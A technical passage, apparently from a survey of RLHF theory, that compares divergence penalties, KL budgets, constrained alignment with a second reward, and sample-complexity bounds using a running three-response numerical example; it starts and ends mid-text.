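κ(y) is zero for every response that the policy actually uses, so for those responses

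f′(ρ(y)) = (r(y) − λ)/β

β·f′(ρ) is the extra penalty for a little more probability on a response. The condition therefore requires reward minus extra penalty to be the same for all responses in use. If it were higher for B than for A, moving a little probability from A to B would improve the objective. Because the objective is concave, a policy that meets the condition is a maximum.

The probabilities must sum to 1, which determines λ for each prompt, and λ can differ between prompts. Comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an added constant, but this constant does not affect the policy because adding it to every reward for that prompt changes only λ. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in its analysis.

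### Exponential, hyperbolic and linear growth

For the reverse KL, f′(t) = log t + 1, so the logarithm of the density ratio rises in a straight line with reward. After normalisation,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. At β = 0.25 the numerators for A, B and C are 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546. Dividing by their sum, 2.111, gives probabilities of 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. Each step of 0.5 in reward multiplies the density ratio by e² ≈ 7.4, whether the step is from A to B or from B to C.

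For the forward KL, f′(t) = −1/t, and the solution is

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

The denominator must be positive for every response, so λ must exceed the highest reward. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that exactly one such λ makes the probabilities sum to 1 when the reference policy has full support. Multiplying both sides by λ − r and summing over responses shows that λ equals β plus the average reward of the optimal policy, which gives a quick check on any numerical solution. In the example with β = 0.60, λ is about 1.0165. The gap λ − r is then 1.0165 for A, 0.5165 for B and 0.0165 for C, and the density ratios are 0.59, 1.16 and 36. The ratio grows hyperbolically with reward, changing little over most of the range and rising steeply near the top.

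With the penalty (β/2)χ², f′(t) = t − 1, and the density ratio itself is linear in reward:

ρ(y) = max(0, 1 + (r(y) − τ)/β)

The multiplier τ is the one written as λ above. As long as no response's probability falls to zero, τ equals the reference policy's average reward, which is 0.055 in the example. At β = 0.0816, the density ratios are 0.33, 6.45 and 12.58, so each 0.5 increase in reward adds about 6.13 to the ratio.

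The maximum with zero takes effect when the penalty is weak. Belousov and Peters show that every response keeps some probability while β is larger than the gap between the reference's average reward and the worst response's reward. In the example this threshold is 0.055, and below it the optimal policy never answers A, although the reference does so nine times in ten. At β = 0.005, the policy never answers B either, so it always answers C. Under either KL penalty, every response the reference can give keeps a positive probability at any β above zero.

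Not all papers include the factor ½. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* uses f(t) = (t − 1)² without it, so its formula has twice the penalty weight in the denominator. That formula gives the same policy in the example if the weight is 0.041 instead of 0.082.

Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties into β(½χ² + KL). At the optimum, ρ + log ρ then rises linearly with reward, where ρ is the density ratio. When ρ is well above 1, the first term dominates and ρ grows almost linearly with reward. Near zero, the logarithm dominates and prevents the policy from dropping a response. They need this property to write the reward as a function of the policy. They prove that when rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy's density ratio is at most about 1 + R/β, up to a constant, compared with exp(R/β) for the reverse KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits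 are 21 and about 485 million. The second limit barely restricts a language model, which can have billions of possible answers that are each extremely rare under the reference.

### Density-ratio caps and support constraints

A more direct way to keep a policy near the reference is to cap its density ratio at some number M. Zhao and colleagues use the optimal policy's largest density ratio as one of their two measures of coverage, so under the cap this measure is at most M.

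The first-order condition now has an additional multiplier for each response at the cap. Responses with a reward above λ get M times their reference probability, those below λ get zero probability, and a response with a reward of exactly λ gets the remaining probability. The learner can find this policy by starting with the best response, raising its probability to M times the reference probability, and moving on to the next best until the total reaches 1.

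With the density ratio capped at M = 7.57, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.076, B 0.681 and A the remaining 0.243. B and C have the same density ratio, although C's reward is twice as high. Until M reaches 10, A keeps some probability and the average reward is M times the reference policy's 0.055. Beyond that, A has no probability left, and raising M moves probability from B to C until the policy always answers C at M = 100.

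A family of penalties studied by Belousov and Peters connects this flat profile with the earlier ones. Its optimal density ratio is

ρ = [1 + (α − 1)(r − τ)/β]^(1/(α − 1))

with any negative bracket set to zero when α is above 1. α = 0 gives the forward KL, the limit α → 1 the reverse KL, and α = 2 half of χ². For larger α the ratio grows more slowly than linearly. Tuned to the same average reward of 0.416, C's probability is about 0.10 at α = 3 and approaches the capped value of 0.076 as α increases. In the other direction, for large negative α, Belousov and Peters recover a familiar rule that gives most of the probability to the best action and spreads the rest evenly.

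A support constraint is much weaker than a cap. It requires the learned policy to give zero probability to whatever has zero probability under the data policy, a definition that *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives for offline reinforcement learning in general. It does not limit the density ratio of other responses. With a known reward, the optimal policy therefore puts all its probability on the best response the reference can produce, which is C in the example, however rare C is.

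The algorithms that Han and colleagues discuss soften this result by adding a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading probability over several actions. In their framework the optimal policy is proportional to

π_data(y|x)^k · exp(r(x, y)/w)

where w is the weight of the entropy bonus and k ≥ 0 sets how strongly the data policy's own probabilities count. k = 1 gives the reverse KL optimum, with w in the place of β. k = 0 corresponds to the support constraint, since common and rare responses then start out equal. With w = 0.25 and k = 0, the probability of C is 0.87, compared with 0.26 at k = 1. The formula at k = 0 doesn't mention the data policy at all, however. What keeps the learned policy inside the support is that their algorithm trains only on actions from the dataset.

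Values of k above 1 exaggerate the data policy's preference for its most common response. In the example, at k = 2 the policy answers A 93 per cent of the time, more often than the reference does, and its average reward drops to 0.040. It may therefore be imprecise to describe large values of k as a move towards imitating the data, as Han and colleagues do.

### The same average reward from different policies

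In the next table, each penalty's strength is set so that the average reward is 0.416. The table also includes the support constraint for comparison, although it has no strength to adjust.

| Penalty or constraint | Setting | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Density ratio of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | none | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.055 |
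| Forward KL | β = 0.60 | 0.532 | 0.105 | 0.364 | 36.4 | 0.416 |
| Reverse KL | β = 0.25 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 25.9 | 0.416 |
| ½χ² plus reverse KL | β = 0.058 | 0.308 | 0.552 | 0.140 | 14.0 | 0.416 |
| ½χ² | β = 0.082 | 0.293 | 0.581 | 0.126 | 12.6 | 0.416 |
| Density-ratio cap | M = 7.57 | 0.243 | 0.681 | 0.076 | 7.6 | 0.416 |
| Support constraint | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

A policy can reach this reward by moving a moderate amount of probability from A to C, which is worth 1, or a larger amount from A mostly to B, which is worth only 0.5. The forward KL penalty is smaller for the first option. C's term in the forward KL is 0.01 × log(0.01/0.364) ≈ −0.04, which slightly lowers the divergence. Almost all of the penalty comes from the probability that A loses, and A loses the least when nearly all of that probability goes to C.

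Under χ², putting a lot of probability on C incurs a large penalty. A probability of 0.364 for C would by itself contribute 0.01 × (36.4 − 1)² ≈ 12.5 to the divergence, while the χ² optimum has a total divergence of 4.4. Relying on B incurs a smaller penalty because B is nine times as common as C under the reference.

The table only partly fits the common textbook description of the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering. Zhao and colleagues repeat this description with the qualification that it holds in certain parametrised cases. The forward KL optimum does keep more probability on A than the other tuned policies do, but it also puts the most probability on a response the reference almost never gives.

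*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which extends DPO to other f-divergences, reports that in trained models the reverse KL typically gave the best alignment but reduced the diversity of the generated text. The closed forms alone don't predict this loss, since the reverse KL optimum spreads its probability most evenly of the tuned policies in the table, with no response above 0.43. The loss may depend more on how far training moved each model, or on what the networks could represent, than on the shape of the optimum.

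### When the general formula holds

The solutions for the three divergences are cases of one formula. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* states it as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · ψ((r(x, y) − τ_x)/β)

where ψ is the inverse of f′, extended by the value zero below the range of f′. The paper requires f to be strictly convex, with a continuous derivative for all positive t and a technical form of continuity at zero. It also requires a reference policy with full support. Under these conditions there is exactly one optimal policy and one normalising constant τ_x per prompt.

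Wu and colleagues state a narrower version in which f′ must be invertible and undefined at zero. The second condition excludes χ², whose slope at zero is finite, and so avoids the case in which the optimal policy gives a response zero probability. The reverse KL, the forward KL, the sum of χ² and KL, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric divergence related to the two KL divergences) all meet both conditions.

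The slope of f at very small and very large density ratios determines whether the optimal policy can have a different support from the reference. If the slope is finite as the density ratio approaches zero, the marginal penalty for removing a response completely is also finite, and the policy drops the response if its reward is low enough. If the slope stays finite as the density ratio goes to infinity, the policy can put probability on a response that the reference never gives, because each unit of probability there adds only β times that limiting slope to the penalty.

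| Divergence | Slope of f near zero | Slope of f at infinity | Can drop a response of the reference | Can use a response the reference never gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −∞ | ∞ | No | No |
| Forward KL | −∞ | 0 | No | Yes |
| ½χ² | −1 | ∞ | Yes | No |
| ½χ² plus reverse KL | −∞ | ∞ | No | No |
| Jensen-Shannon | −∞ | log 2 | No | Yes |
| Total variation | −½ | ½ | Yes | Yes |

Total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, satisfies neither version of the conditions because f(t) = ½|t − 1| is made of two straight lines. *Beyond Reverse KL* also lists it as a divergence that its method doesn't handle well. The optimal policy is still easy to find directly. Moving a unit of probability from one response to another always adds β to the penalty, so the optimal policy moves all of a response's probability to the best response if the difference in reward exceeds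 β, and none if it is smaller. In the example, the policy stays at the reference for β above 1. Just below 1, all of A's probability moves to C, and the average reward jumps from 0.055 to 0.955. A policy with an average reward of 0.416 is optimal only at β = 1, where it ties with many others.

Under the forward KL, the optimal policy can use a response that the reference never produces. Suppose the reference gives A a probability of 0.91, B 0.09 and C zero. The reverse KL and χ² are then infinite for any policy that uses C, and a cap of 7.57 times the reference probability keeps C at zero. The forward KL averages only over responses that the reference produces, so using C does not make it infinite. At β = 0.60 the optimum has λ = 1, with probabilities of 0.546 for A, 0.108 for B and 0.346 for C. C gets almost as much as it did when the reference gave it a probability of 0.01.

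This does no harm when the reward is known, since C is the best response. But Zhao and colleagues point out that when the reward has to be learned, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β below 1, offline data may not be enough to identify the forward KL optimum in this situation unless the reward class links unseen responses to seen ones. They address this by searching only among policies restricted to the reference's own responses, which adds a support constraint to the penalty.

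That remedy has no effect on a response that is merely very rare. If the reference gives C a probability of 0.0001 and the difference is added to A, the forward KL optimum at β = 0.60 still answers C with probability 0.346. With the settings in the earlier table, C's probability is 0.0035 under the reverse KL, 0.0013 under χ² and 0.0008 under the cap. Unlike the forward KL, these three limit the density ratio by an amount that doesn't depend on how rare the response is, so the response's probability shrinks along with its reference probability.

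### Why β is not a common scale

At β = 0.25, the optimal policy has an average reward of 0.75 under forward KL, 0.42 under reverse KL and 0.17 under (β/2)χ². An experiment comparing the three at this β would mostly measure how far each policy had moved from the reference. To reach the same reward in the example, β must be more than seven times as large for forward KL as for χ².

The divergences themselves don't offer a common scale either. The next table measures four of the equal-reward policies by every yardstick.

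| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL | χ² | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL optimum | 1.04 | 0.42 | 12.7 | 36.4 |
| Reverse KL optimum | 0.92 | 0.53 | 7.0 | 25.9 |
| ½χ² optimum | 1.07 | 0.82 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| Capped optimum | 1.21 | 0.97 | 4.8 | 7.6 |

Each policy has the lowest value of the four on its own measure, because a policy with the same reward and a smaller divergence would have scored better. A small KL divergence is a poor guide to the largest density ratio. The reverse KL optimum is the closest of the four to the reference in reverse KL, yet it makes C 26 times as likely as the reference does. Huang and colleagues note that the reverse KL never exceeds χ², so a small χ² does guarantee a small reverse KL.

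With a very strong penalty the differences vanish. Near a density ratio of 1, the three functions t log t, −log t and ½(t − 1)² have the same curvature, and every optimum is approximately

ρ(y) ≈ 1 + (r(y) − average reward of the reference)/β

At β = 10, all three policies have an average reward of 0.058, barely above the reference policy's 0.055. Belousov and Peters also describe the opposite limit, in which β goes to zero and every penalty in their family leads to always picking the best response. The choice of penalty matters between these extremes, where the policy earns noticeably more reward than the reference but still depends on it.

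## What changes when the penalty becomes a hard constraint?

A developer who finds β hard to interpret can instead limit the distance from the reference policy. The learner then maximises average reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ B, where B is the limit in nats, the unit of a divergence computed with natural logarithms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly describes training as spending a "KL budget". For a single prompt with a known reward, the penalty and the constraint lead to the same policies. The two differ when the reward's scale changes, when prompts differ, or when the learner has to estimate the reward.

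### From a budget to a penalty and back

Lagrangian duality connects the two problems. It attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to the budget and considers

E_π[r] − β · (KL(π‖π_ref) − B)

A policy within the budget scores at least its own average reward on this expression. The maximum over all policies is therefore an upper bound on what the budget allows. The maximising policy is the reverse KL optimum, and the bound is

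g(β) = β · (B + log Z_β)

where Z_β is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. The slope of g is B minus the divergence of the optimal policy at β, so the bound is tightest at the β whose policy exactly uses up the budget. In the running example with B = 0.917, the bound is 0.56 at β = 0.5 and also at β = 0.125. At β = 0.25 it is 0.25 × (0.917 + 0.747) = 0.416. The policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26 earns exactly this much within the budget, so no other policy within it can do better.

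Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove the equivalence in both directions for a single prompt. A penalised optimum also solves the constrained problem whose budget equals its divergence, because any policy with a higher reward and no larger divergence would have a higher penalised score. *Advanced Policies* (2020) points out that this argument doesn't depend on how the divergence varies with β. The other direction uses the concavity of the problem and the existence of a policy strictly inside the budget, such as the reference policy when B is positive.

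In the example, each budget between 0 and log 100 ≈ 4.6 corresponds to exactly one β. With a larger budget, the learner always answers C and the constraint has no effect. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar result for the usual penalised objective with an added limit on the KL divergence between the policy and a chosen target distribution. If the added limit binds, it is equivalent to a penalty with some positive weight, and if it is looser, it has no effect.

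Without concavity, a policy can be optimal under a budget but not under any penalty. Suppose the learner must choose between keeping the reference policy, always answering B and always answering C. Their divergences are 0, 2.41 and 4.61, and their rewards are 0.055, 0.5 and 1. With a budget of 3, "always B" is best. Under a penalty, the reference policy is best for β above 0.205 and "always C" is best below it, so "always B" is never best. A neural network may be able to represent two policies but not every mixture of them, so the exact equivalence isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

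### The scale of the reward

Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best within a fixed divergence budget. The β that yields this policy doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and the probability of C stays at 0.26. If β stays at 0.25 instead, the probability of C rises to 0.84 and the divergence rises from 0.92 to 3.67.

The scale of a fitted reward depends on how developers collect votes, because the fitted gap between two responses is the log-odds that one beats the other. Suppose a developer records the majority choice of three independent annotators instead of one person's choice. C then beats A in 82 per cent of comparisons instead of 73 per cent, and the fitted gap rises from 1 to about 1.53. With the penalty at β = 0.25, this raises C's probability to 0.62, although nobody's opinion of the responses has changed. Under the budget, C's probability stays at about 0.26.

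*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), a general reinforcement learning method, replaces its KL penalty with a hard limit because the relative scale of the reward and the divergence is arbitrary. *SPO* (2024) does the same and describes the limit as less sensitive to reward scale in practice. Both methods limit the distance from the current policy at each update, so they do not bound the total distance from a fixed reference policy. In RLHF, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust the penalty weight β during training to keep the divergence near a target value. Such a run has something close to a hard limit on divergence, even if its description mentions only a penalty.

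### One budget for all prompts or one for each

A developer can limit either the average divergence across prompts or the divergence on each prompt. A limit on the average has one Lagrange multiplier, as in SPO's dual function, while per-prompt limits have one multiplier for each prompt. The usual RLHF penalty has a single β, so it corresponds to a limit on the average.

Suppose a second prompt is as common as the first and has the same reference probabilities, but its rewards are 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The next table compares a budget of 0.917 averaged over both prompts with a budget of 0.917 for each prompt.

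| Budget | Matching β, prompts 1 and 2 | Probability of C, prompts 1 and 2 | Divergence, prompts 1 and 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | 0.203 for both | 0.41 and 0.09 | 1.61 and 0.22 | 0.337 |
| Separate for each prompt | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.26 and 0.26 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.312 |

The average budget yields more reward because it allows larger departures from the reference policy where they gain more. But it gives weak protection on any single prompt. If every prompt had the first prompt's rewards and reference probabilities, a policy that always answered C on a fifth of prompts and copied the reference policy on the rest would have an average divergence of about 0.92. Separate budgets for each prompt prevent this, but they allow the same departure whether a little or a lot is at stake.

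### When the reward is an estimate

Errors in the fitted reward affect the two formulations differently. Suppose C wins only 11 of its 18 comparisons with A, so that C's fitted reward is 0.45 instead of 1. With β fixed at 0.25, the learner's divergence from the reference policy falls to 0.40 and its true average reward falls to 0.24. With the budget fixed at 0.917, the learner moves most of the probability to B instead, giving A, B and C probabilities of 0.34, 0.61 and 0.05. Its true average reward is then 0.36.

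The budget does worse than a fixed β when the true differences are small. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is slightly worse, but C happens to win 10 of its 18 comparisons with A, giving a fitted gap of 0.22 in C's favor. With β fixed at 0.25, this error raises C's probability from 0.01 to 0.024, and a smaller gap would raise it less. Under the budget, C's probability rises to 0.34 for any positive gap, because the learner uses the whole budget regardless of the gap's size.

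The β that matches a given budget also changes with the error. In the first case it drops from 0.25 to 0.17. Gölz and colleagues similarly note that when a reward is fitted to people who disagree, the multiplier that makes the KL limit tight may differ between the fitted reward and people's true average utility. A developer who tunes β to reach a target divergence under the fitted reward may therefore have the wrong β for the true one.

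### A minimum for a second reward

A KL budget limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* keeps the KL penalty and adds a requirement on a second reward. Two groups of people judge the same pairs of responses, and the learner fits a reward to each group's votes. It then solves

maximise E_π[r1] − β · KL(π‖π_0) subject to E_π[r2] ≥ J_min

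Here r1 is the reward for the main group, r2 is the reward for a group whose welfare the developer wants to protect, and π_0 is the reference policy. The two rewards can also stand for two criteria, such as helpfulness and safety.

The requirement has its own multiplier λ ≥ 0. For a fixed λ, the best policy is the reverse KL optimum for a combined reward,

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp((r1 + λ·r2)/β)

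and the dual function is

g(λ) = β · E_x[log Z_λ(x)] − λ · J_min

where Z_λ(x) normalises the policy for prompt x. The slope of g is the average r2 of π_λ minus J_min. If the slope is negative at λ = 0, the unconstrained policy falls short of the requirement, and the learner raises λ until the slope reaches zero.

Suppose r2 is 1 for A and B and 0 for C, perhaps because the complete answer reveals something about the second group. Let J_min be 0.9 and β be 0.25. Without the requirement, C has a probability of 0.259 and the average r2 is 0.741. At λ ≈ 0.29 the policy becomes (0.52, 0.38, 0.10), which meets the requirement exactly, and the average r1 falls from 0.416 to 0.291. A and B keep their relative probabilities because r2 is the same for both. Raising β to about 0.38 instead would also bring C down to 0.10, but the average r1 would be only 0.22, since a stronger penalty also moves probability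 from B back to A. λ is the rate at which the best penalised score falls as J_min rises, so raising J_min by 0.01 would lower that score by about 0.003.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they cannot supply the fixed zero point that the threshold needs. The same votes would also fit r2 = (0, 0, −1), under which no policy reaches 0.9. The paper therefore requires J_min to be on the same calibrated scale as r2. As an alternative, it mentions limiting the change in r2 relative to the reference policy, which would allow a drop of 0.09 in the example. Safety labels can also provide information about the zero point. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) builds its constraint for robot-control tasks from labels that mark each stretch of behaviour as safe or unsafe.

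### What the constrained guarantee assumes and delivers

The paper assumes that the reference policy has full support and that both rewards are linear in known features. It also assumes that differences between responses vary in every feature direction, so that unlimited votes would determine the weights. Finally, it assumes Slater's condition, which means that some policy exceeds the threshold by a positive margin ρ.

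Rare responses can still weaken the guarantee. If B and C each have a separate feature in the example, the smallest eigenvalue of the feature-difference matrix is about 0.02, because C appears in only 2 per cent of pairs. By the paper's simplest sufficient condition, a sample of about 7,700 comparisons is then enough to keep the sample matrix's smallest eigenvalue at or above half this value, with a failure probability of 0.05/3.

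Write ε1 and ε2 for bounds on the errors in the two fitted rewards. After T steps of gradient descent on λ, the returned policy violates the requirement by at most ε2 plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. A conservative version raises the threshold by ε2 and searches for λ by repeated halving. With high probability its policy meets the true requirement, and its penalised score is below the best possible by at most

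min(2ε1, ε1²/(2β)) + 2λε2

plus a term for the unfinished search, where λ is the multiplier it returns. Errors in r1 have only a squared effect when they are small, because the KL penalty makes the score flat near its maximum. Errors in r2 have a proportional effect because they shift the boundary of the allowed set.

For instance, suppose both error bounds are 0.05 and the estimates happen to be correct. The conservative learner requires an average r2 of 0.95, so it halves C's probability to 0.05. Average r1 falls from 0.291 to 0.252. The penalised score drops by about 0.018, which is within the bound of 0.052.

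These guarantees all concern averages over the prompt distribution. A policy that answered C on every tenth prompt and on no others would satisfy the example's requirement but fail the second group completely on those prompts. The guarantees also require exact averages under each candidate policy, which the paper acknowledges is a substantial assumption for unrestricted text generation.

### Why the requirement must be strictly achievable

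The reference policy has an average r2 of 0.99, so it proves that the requirement of 0.9 can be met with a margin of 0.09. The margin also bounds the multiplier:

λ ≤ (best penalised score without the requirement − penalised score of the strictly feasible policy)/ρ

With the reference policy in this role, the bound is (0.187 − 0.055)/0.09 ≈ 1.5, compared with the actual value of 0.29. The algorithm needs such a bound to set the range of its search.

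If J_min were 1, policies that never answer C would meet the requirement, but none could exceed it. The best of them answers A with probability 0.58 and B with probability 0.42. The exponential formula gives C some probability at every finite λ, so no finite λ produces this policy, and the dual problem would have no solution.

The reference policy need not satisfy the constraint. In the paper's experiment on human judgements of safety and helpfulness, the reference policy scored −0.887 on fitted helpfulness, and the threshold was −0.647. The trained policy scored −0.648 on the training data and −0.629 on the test data, and its fitted safety score also improved. The researchers guaranteed that a strictly feasible policy existed by setting the threshold 70 per cent of the way from the reference policy's score to the highest score available. These scores come from the fitted rewards, so they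 do not show that people would have found the answers helpful enough.

The paper also shows how to check Slater's condition from data. The learner finds the policy with the highest fitted r2 and subtracts a bound on the estimation error from that r2 value. If the result exceeds J_min, the condition holds with high probability. If it doesn't, the condition may still hold, since more data could reduce the error bound.

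*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a similar assumption, that some policy has an expected true cost strictly below the limit of zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses two versions of this condition, one for all possible policies and one for the policies that a given network can represent.

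| Paper | Constraint | What must be strictly feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Gölz and colleagues | KL budget | The reference policy, automatically for any positive budget |
| *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* | Minimum average r2 | Some policy, by a margin ρ |
| *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* | Maximum average cost | Some policy, with no stated margin |
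| Li and colleagues, all policies | Minimum for each constrained reward | One policy, by a margin ξ on every constraint |
| Li and colleagues, network policies | Same | One setting of the network's parameters, by a margin ξ on every constraint |

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with two responses and a constraint that the first have a probability of at most 0.3, which is exactly its probability under the reference policy. The reference policy therefore has no margin, but always giving the second response leaves a margin of 0.3, so the condition holds. The standard procedure, which alternately updates the policy and the multiplier, still does not converge on this problem. Their method predicts the next update before making it, and it converges. This matters because developers deploy the last model that training produces, while guarantees for the standard procedure usually apply to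 an average over the whole run.

With several constraints, having a strictly feasible policy for each one does not guarantee that a single policy satisfies them all. In the running example, suppose the average r1 must be at least 0.6 and the average r2 at least 0.9. "Always C" exceeds the first minimum, and "always A" exceeds the second. No policy meets both, because the r2 constraint limits C's probability to 0.1, so the average r1 is at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

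## How does the choice of penalty change the amount of data needed?

When the learner has to estimate the reward, the penalty determines both which policy is best and how much an error in the estimate reduces performance. With a strong enough KL penalty, n comparisons can bring the learner within about 1/n of the penalised optimum, whereas its shortfall in plain reward generally shrinks only as 1/√n. Ignoring constants, reaching a shortfall of 0.01 takes 100 comparisons at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. However, the constants matter because they depend on β and on how well the data cover the benchmark policy. The benchmark may also be a poor policy, in which case coming close to it doesn't ensure good performance.

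### Why small reward errors cost only their square

For the reverse KL penalty, Zhao and colleagues derive an exact formula for the shortfall in their 2025 paper. The penalised optimum π* is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so the reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the penalised score J gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π*)

This divergence is zero when π equals π* and grows quadratically for small departures from π*. If the fitted reward is wrong by a small amount Δ(y) for each response y, the loss is approximately (η/2) times the variance of Δ under π*, where η = 1/β.

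The next table shows the effect in the running example at β = 0.25, when the learner underestimates C's reward and estimates the other two correctly.

| Error in C's reward | Loss in average true reward | Loss in penalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.0009 |
| 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.0002 |

At the penalised optimum, a small move away from C loses reward but reduces the penalty by almost the same amount. Halving the error therefore roughly halves the loss in reward but quarters the loss in penalised score. Since statistical errors shrink as 1/√n, the loss in penalised score shrinks as 1/n. Without a penalty, the objective is linear in the probabilities, and a learner that cannot tell which of two responses is better when their rewards differ by 1/√n may lose that whole difference.

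Earlier proofs did not use this curvature. In the usual argument for a pessimistic learner, the KL terms cancel and leave the average error in the reward under π*, which shrinks only as 1/√n. The guarantee of Xiong and colleagues therefore requires data in proportion to 1/ε², even though it concerns the penalised score.

### Reverse KL with all-policy coverage

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved a bound proportional to 1/ε for this setting. Their coverage number, D², measures how far two candidate rewards can disagree about one response when they nearly agree on the reference policy's samples. It is the largest ratio of their squared disagreement on that response to their average squared disagreement on the samples. With numerical scores and an unrestricted reward class, the largest ratio for a response is one over its reference probability. In the running example, D² is 100 because C has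 a reference probability of 0.01.

Their algorithm is partly online. It first collects feedback on responses from the reference policy, fits a reward, and then collects new feedback on responses from the resulting policy. It needs about

max(η²D², η/ε) · log 𝒩

samples, where 𝒩 is again the number of effectively different reward functions. Coverage does not multiply 1/ε here. Once the reward error is below about 1/η for every response, the fitted policy's probabilities are within a constant factor of the optimum's, so its own samples cover the optimum well. The first stage needs about η²D² samples to get that far.

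An offline learner cannot run the second stage. When the 2025 paper adapts the analysis to a fixed dataset, the number of samples required becomes ηD²/ε times the same logarithm. For β = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the partly online method needs 1,600 samples and the offline method needs 40,000.

The offline proof requires all-policy coverage because it bounds the loss using an intermediate policy that isn't known in advance. The bound is η times the average squared reward error under this policy, which is optimal for some mixture of the true and fitted rewards. If the fitted reward is too high for a rare response, the intermediate policy may choose that response often.

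### KL-PCB and the role of pessimism

Coverage of the optimum is enough for this bound if the learner only underestimates rewards, but not if it overestimates them. Suppose C's true reward is 0 but its fitted reward is 1. At β = 0.25, the true optimum answers C 0.6 per cent of the time and the learner 26 per cent, for a loss of 0.185 in penalised score. But η times the average squared error under the true optimum is only 0.025, so good coverage of the optimum would not have ruled out this loss. If the true reward is instead 1 and the fitted reward 0, the loss is 0.067 and the same expression is 1.03, which exceeds the loss.

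KL-PCB, the algorithm in the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, therefore makes every estimate too low with high probability:

1. It fits a reward to the data by least squares.
2. It subtracts an allowance for error from each response's fitted reward. The allowance is larger for responses that the data cover badly.
3. It puts the reduced rewards into the exponential formula for the reverse KL optimum.

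In the earlier example with 100 scores, only one of them for C, subtracting allowances of 1/√count gave A, B and C reduced rewards of −0.11, 0.17 and 0. At β = 0.25, KL-PCB gives them probabilities of 0.76, 0.23 and 0.01. If C's single score was a fluke and its true reward is 0, this policy loses 0.022, compared with 0.185 for a learner that uses the average scores without subtracting allowances. If all the average scores are right, KL-PCB loses 0.082 and the other learner loses nothing.

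The allowances in the theorems are larger. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses one that would subtract about 4.4/√count here at 95 per cent confidence. The reduced rewards would be −0.46, −0.96 and −3.4, and the policy would answer A nearly 99 per cent of the time. Its average reward would be 0.007, worse than the untrained model's 0.055. KL-PCB lacks FREEHAND's protection against falling below a baseline because it evaluates each response's reward separately rather than a policy's advantage over the reference. Raising negative values to zero would fix this particular case, because all three rewards would then be zero and the algorithm would return the reference policy.

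The proof that single-policy coverage suffices has three steps:

1. The loss is at most η times the average squared error under the intermediate policy, as before.
2. Moving from the true optimum towards the learned policy can only lower this average. The learned policy takes probability away from the responses it underestimates most, which are also those with the largest squared errors. Formally, the derivative is η times the covariance between the error and its square, and a variable that is never positive cannot be positively correlated with its square.
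3. The average is therefore highest under the true optimum, where single-policy coverage controls it.

The number of samples needed is then about η · D²_π* · log 𝒩/ε, where D²_π* averages the coverage ratio over the optimum's responses instead of taking the worst one. In the example, this average is about 30, compared with a worst ratio of 100, so the requirement falls from 40,000 samples to 12,000.

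A lower bound in the same paper shows that a coverage factor is unavoidable for reverse KL. The hard problems have two responses for each prompt, one of which the reference policy gives with probability 1/C. After n samples for a prompt, the learner has seen this response about n/C times, so its estimate of the reward has an error of about √(C/n). The rewards are chosen so that the optimal policy gives both responses about equal probability, where the policy is most sensitive to errors in reward. The loss is then proportional to η times the squared error, or ηC/n.

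The upper and lower bounds use different coverage measures, D²_π* and the optimum's largest density ratio, so they match only approximately. Neither measure always exceeds the other by more than a constant factor. For example, when a rare response shares features with common ones, D²_π* can stay small however large the density ratio becomes.

The paper extends both bounds to pairwise comparisons by replacing least squares with the maximum-likelihood fit to the votes, but its experiments use numerical rewards. In simulations with two responses, the penalised loss fell roughly as 1/n. Another experiment used images of handwritten digits as prompts and the ten digits as responses. It compared a reference policy that chose digits uniformly with one that chose "0" half the time and otherwise chose uniformly from all ten. Under the KL penalty, the two policies led to clearly different losses when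 data were scarce, but the difference shrank with more data. These results agree with the theory in settings that meet its assumptions, but none of the experiments involves text or human judgements.

### When the fast rate begins

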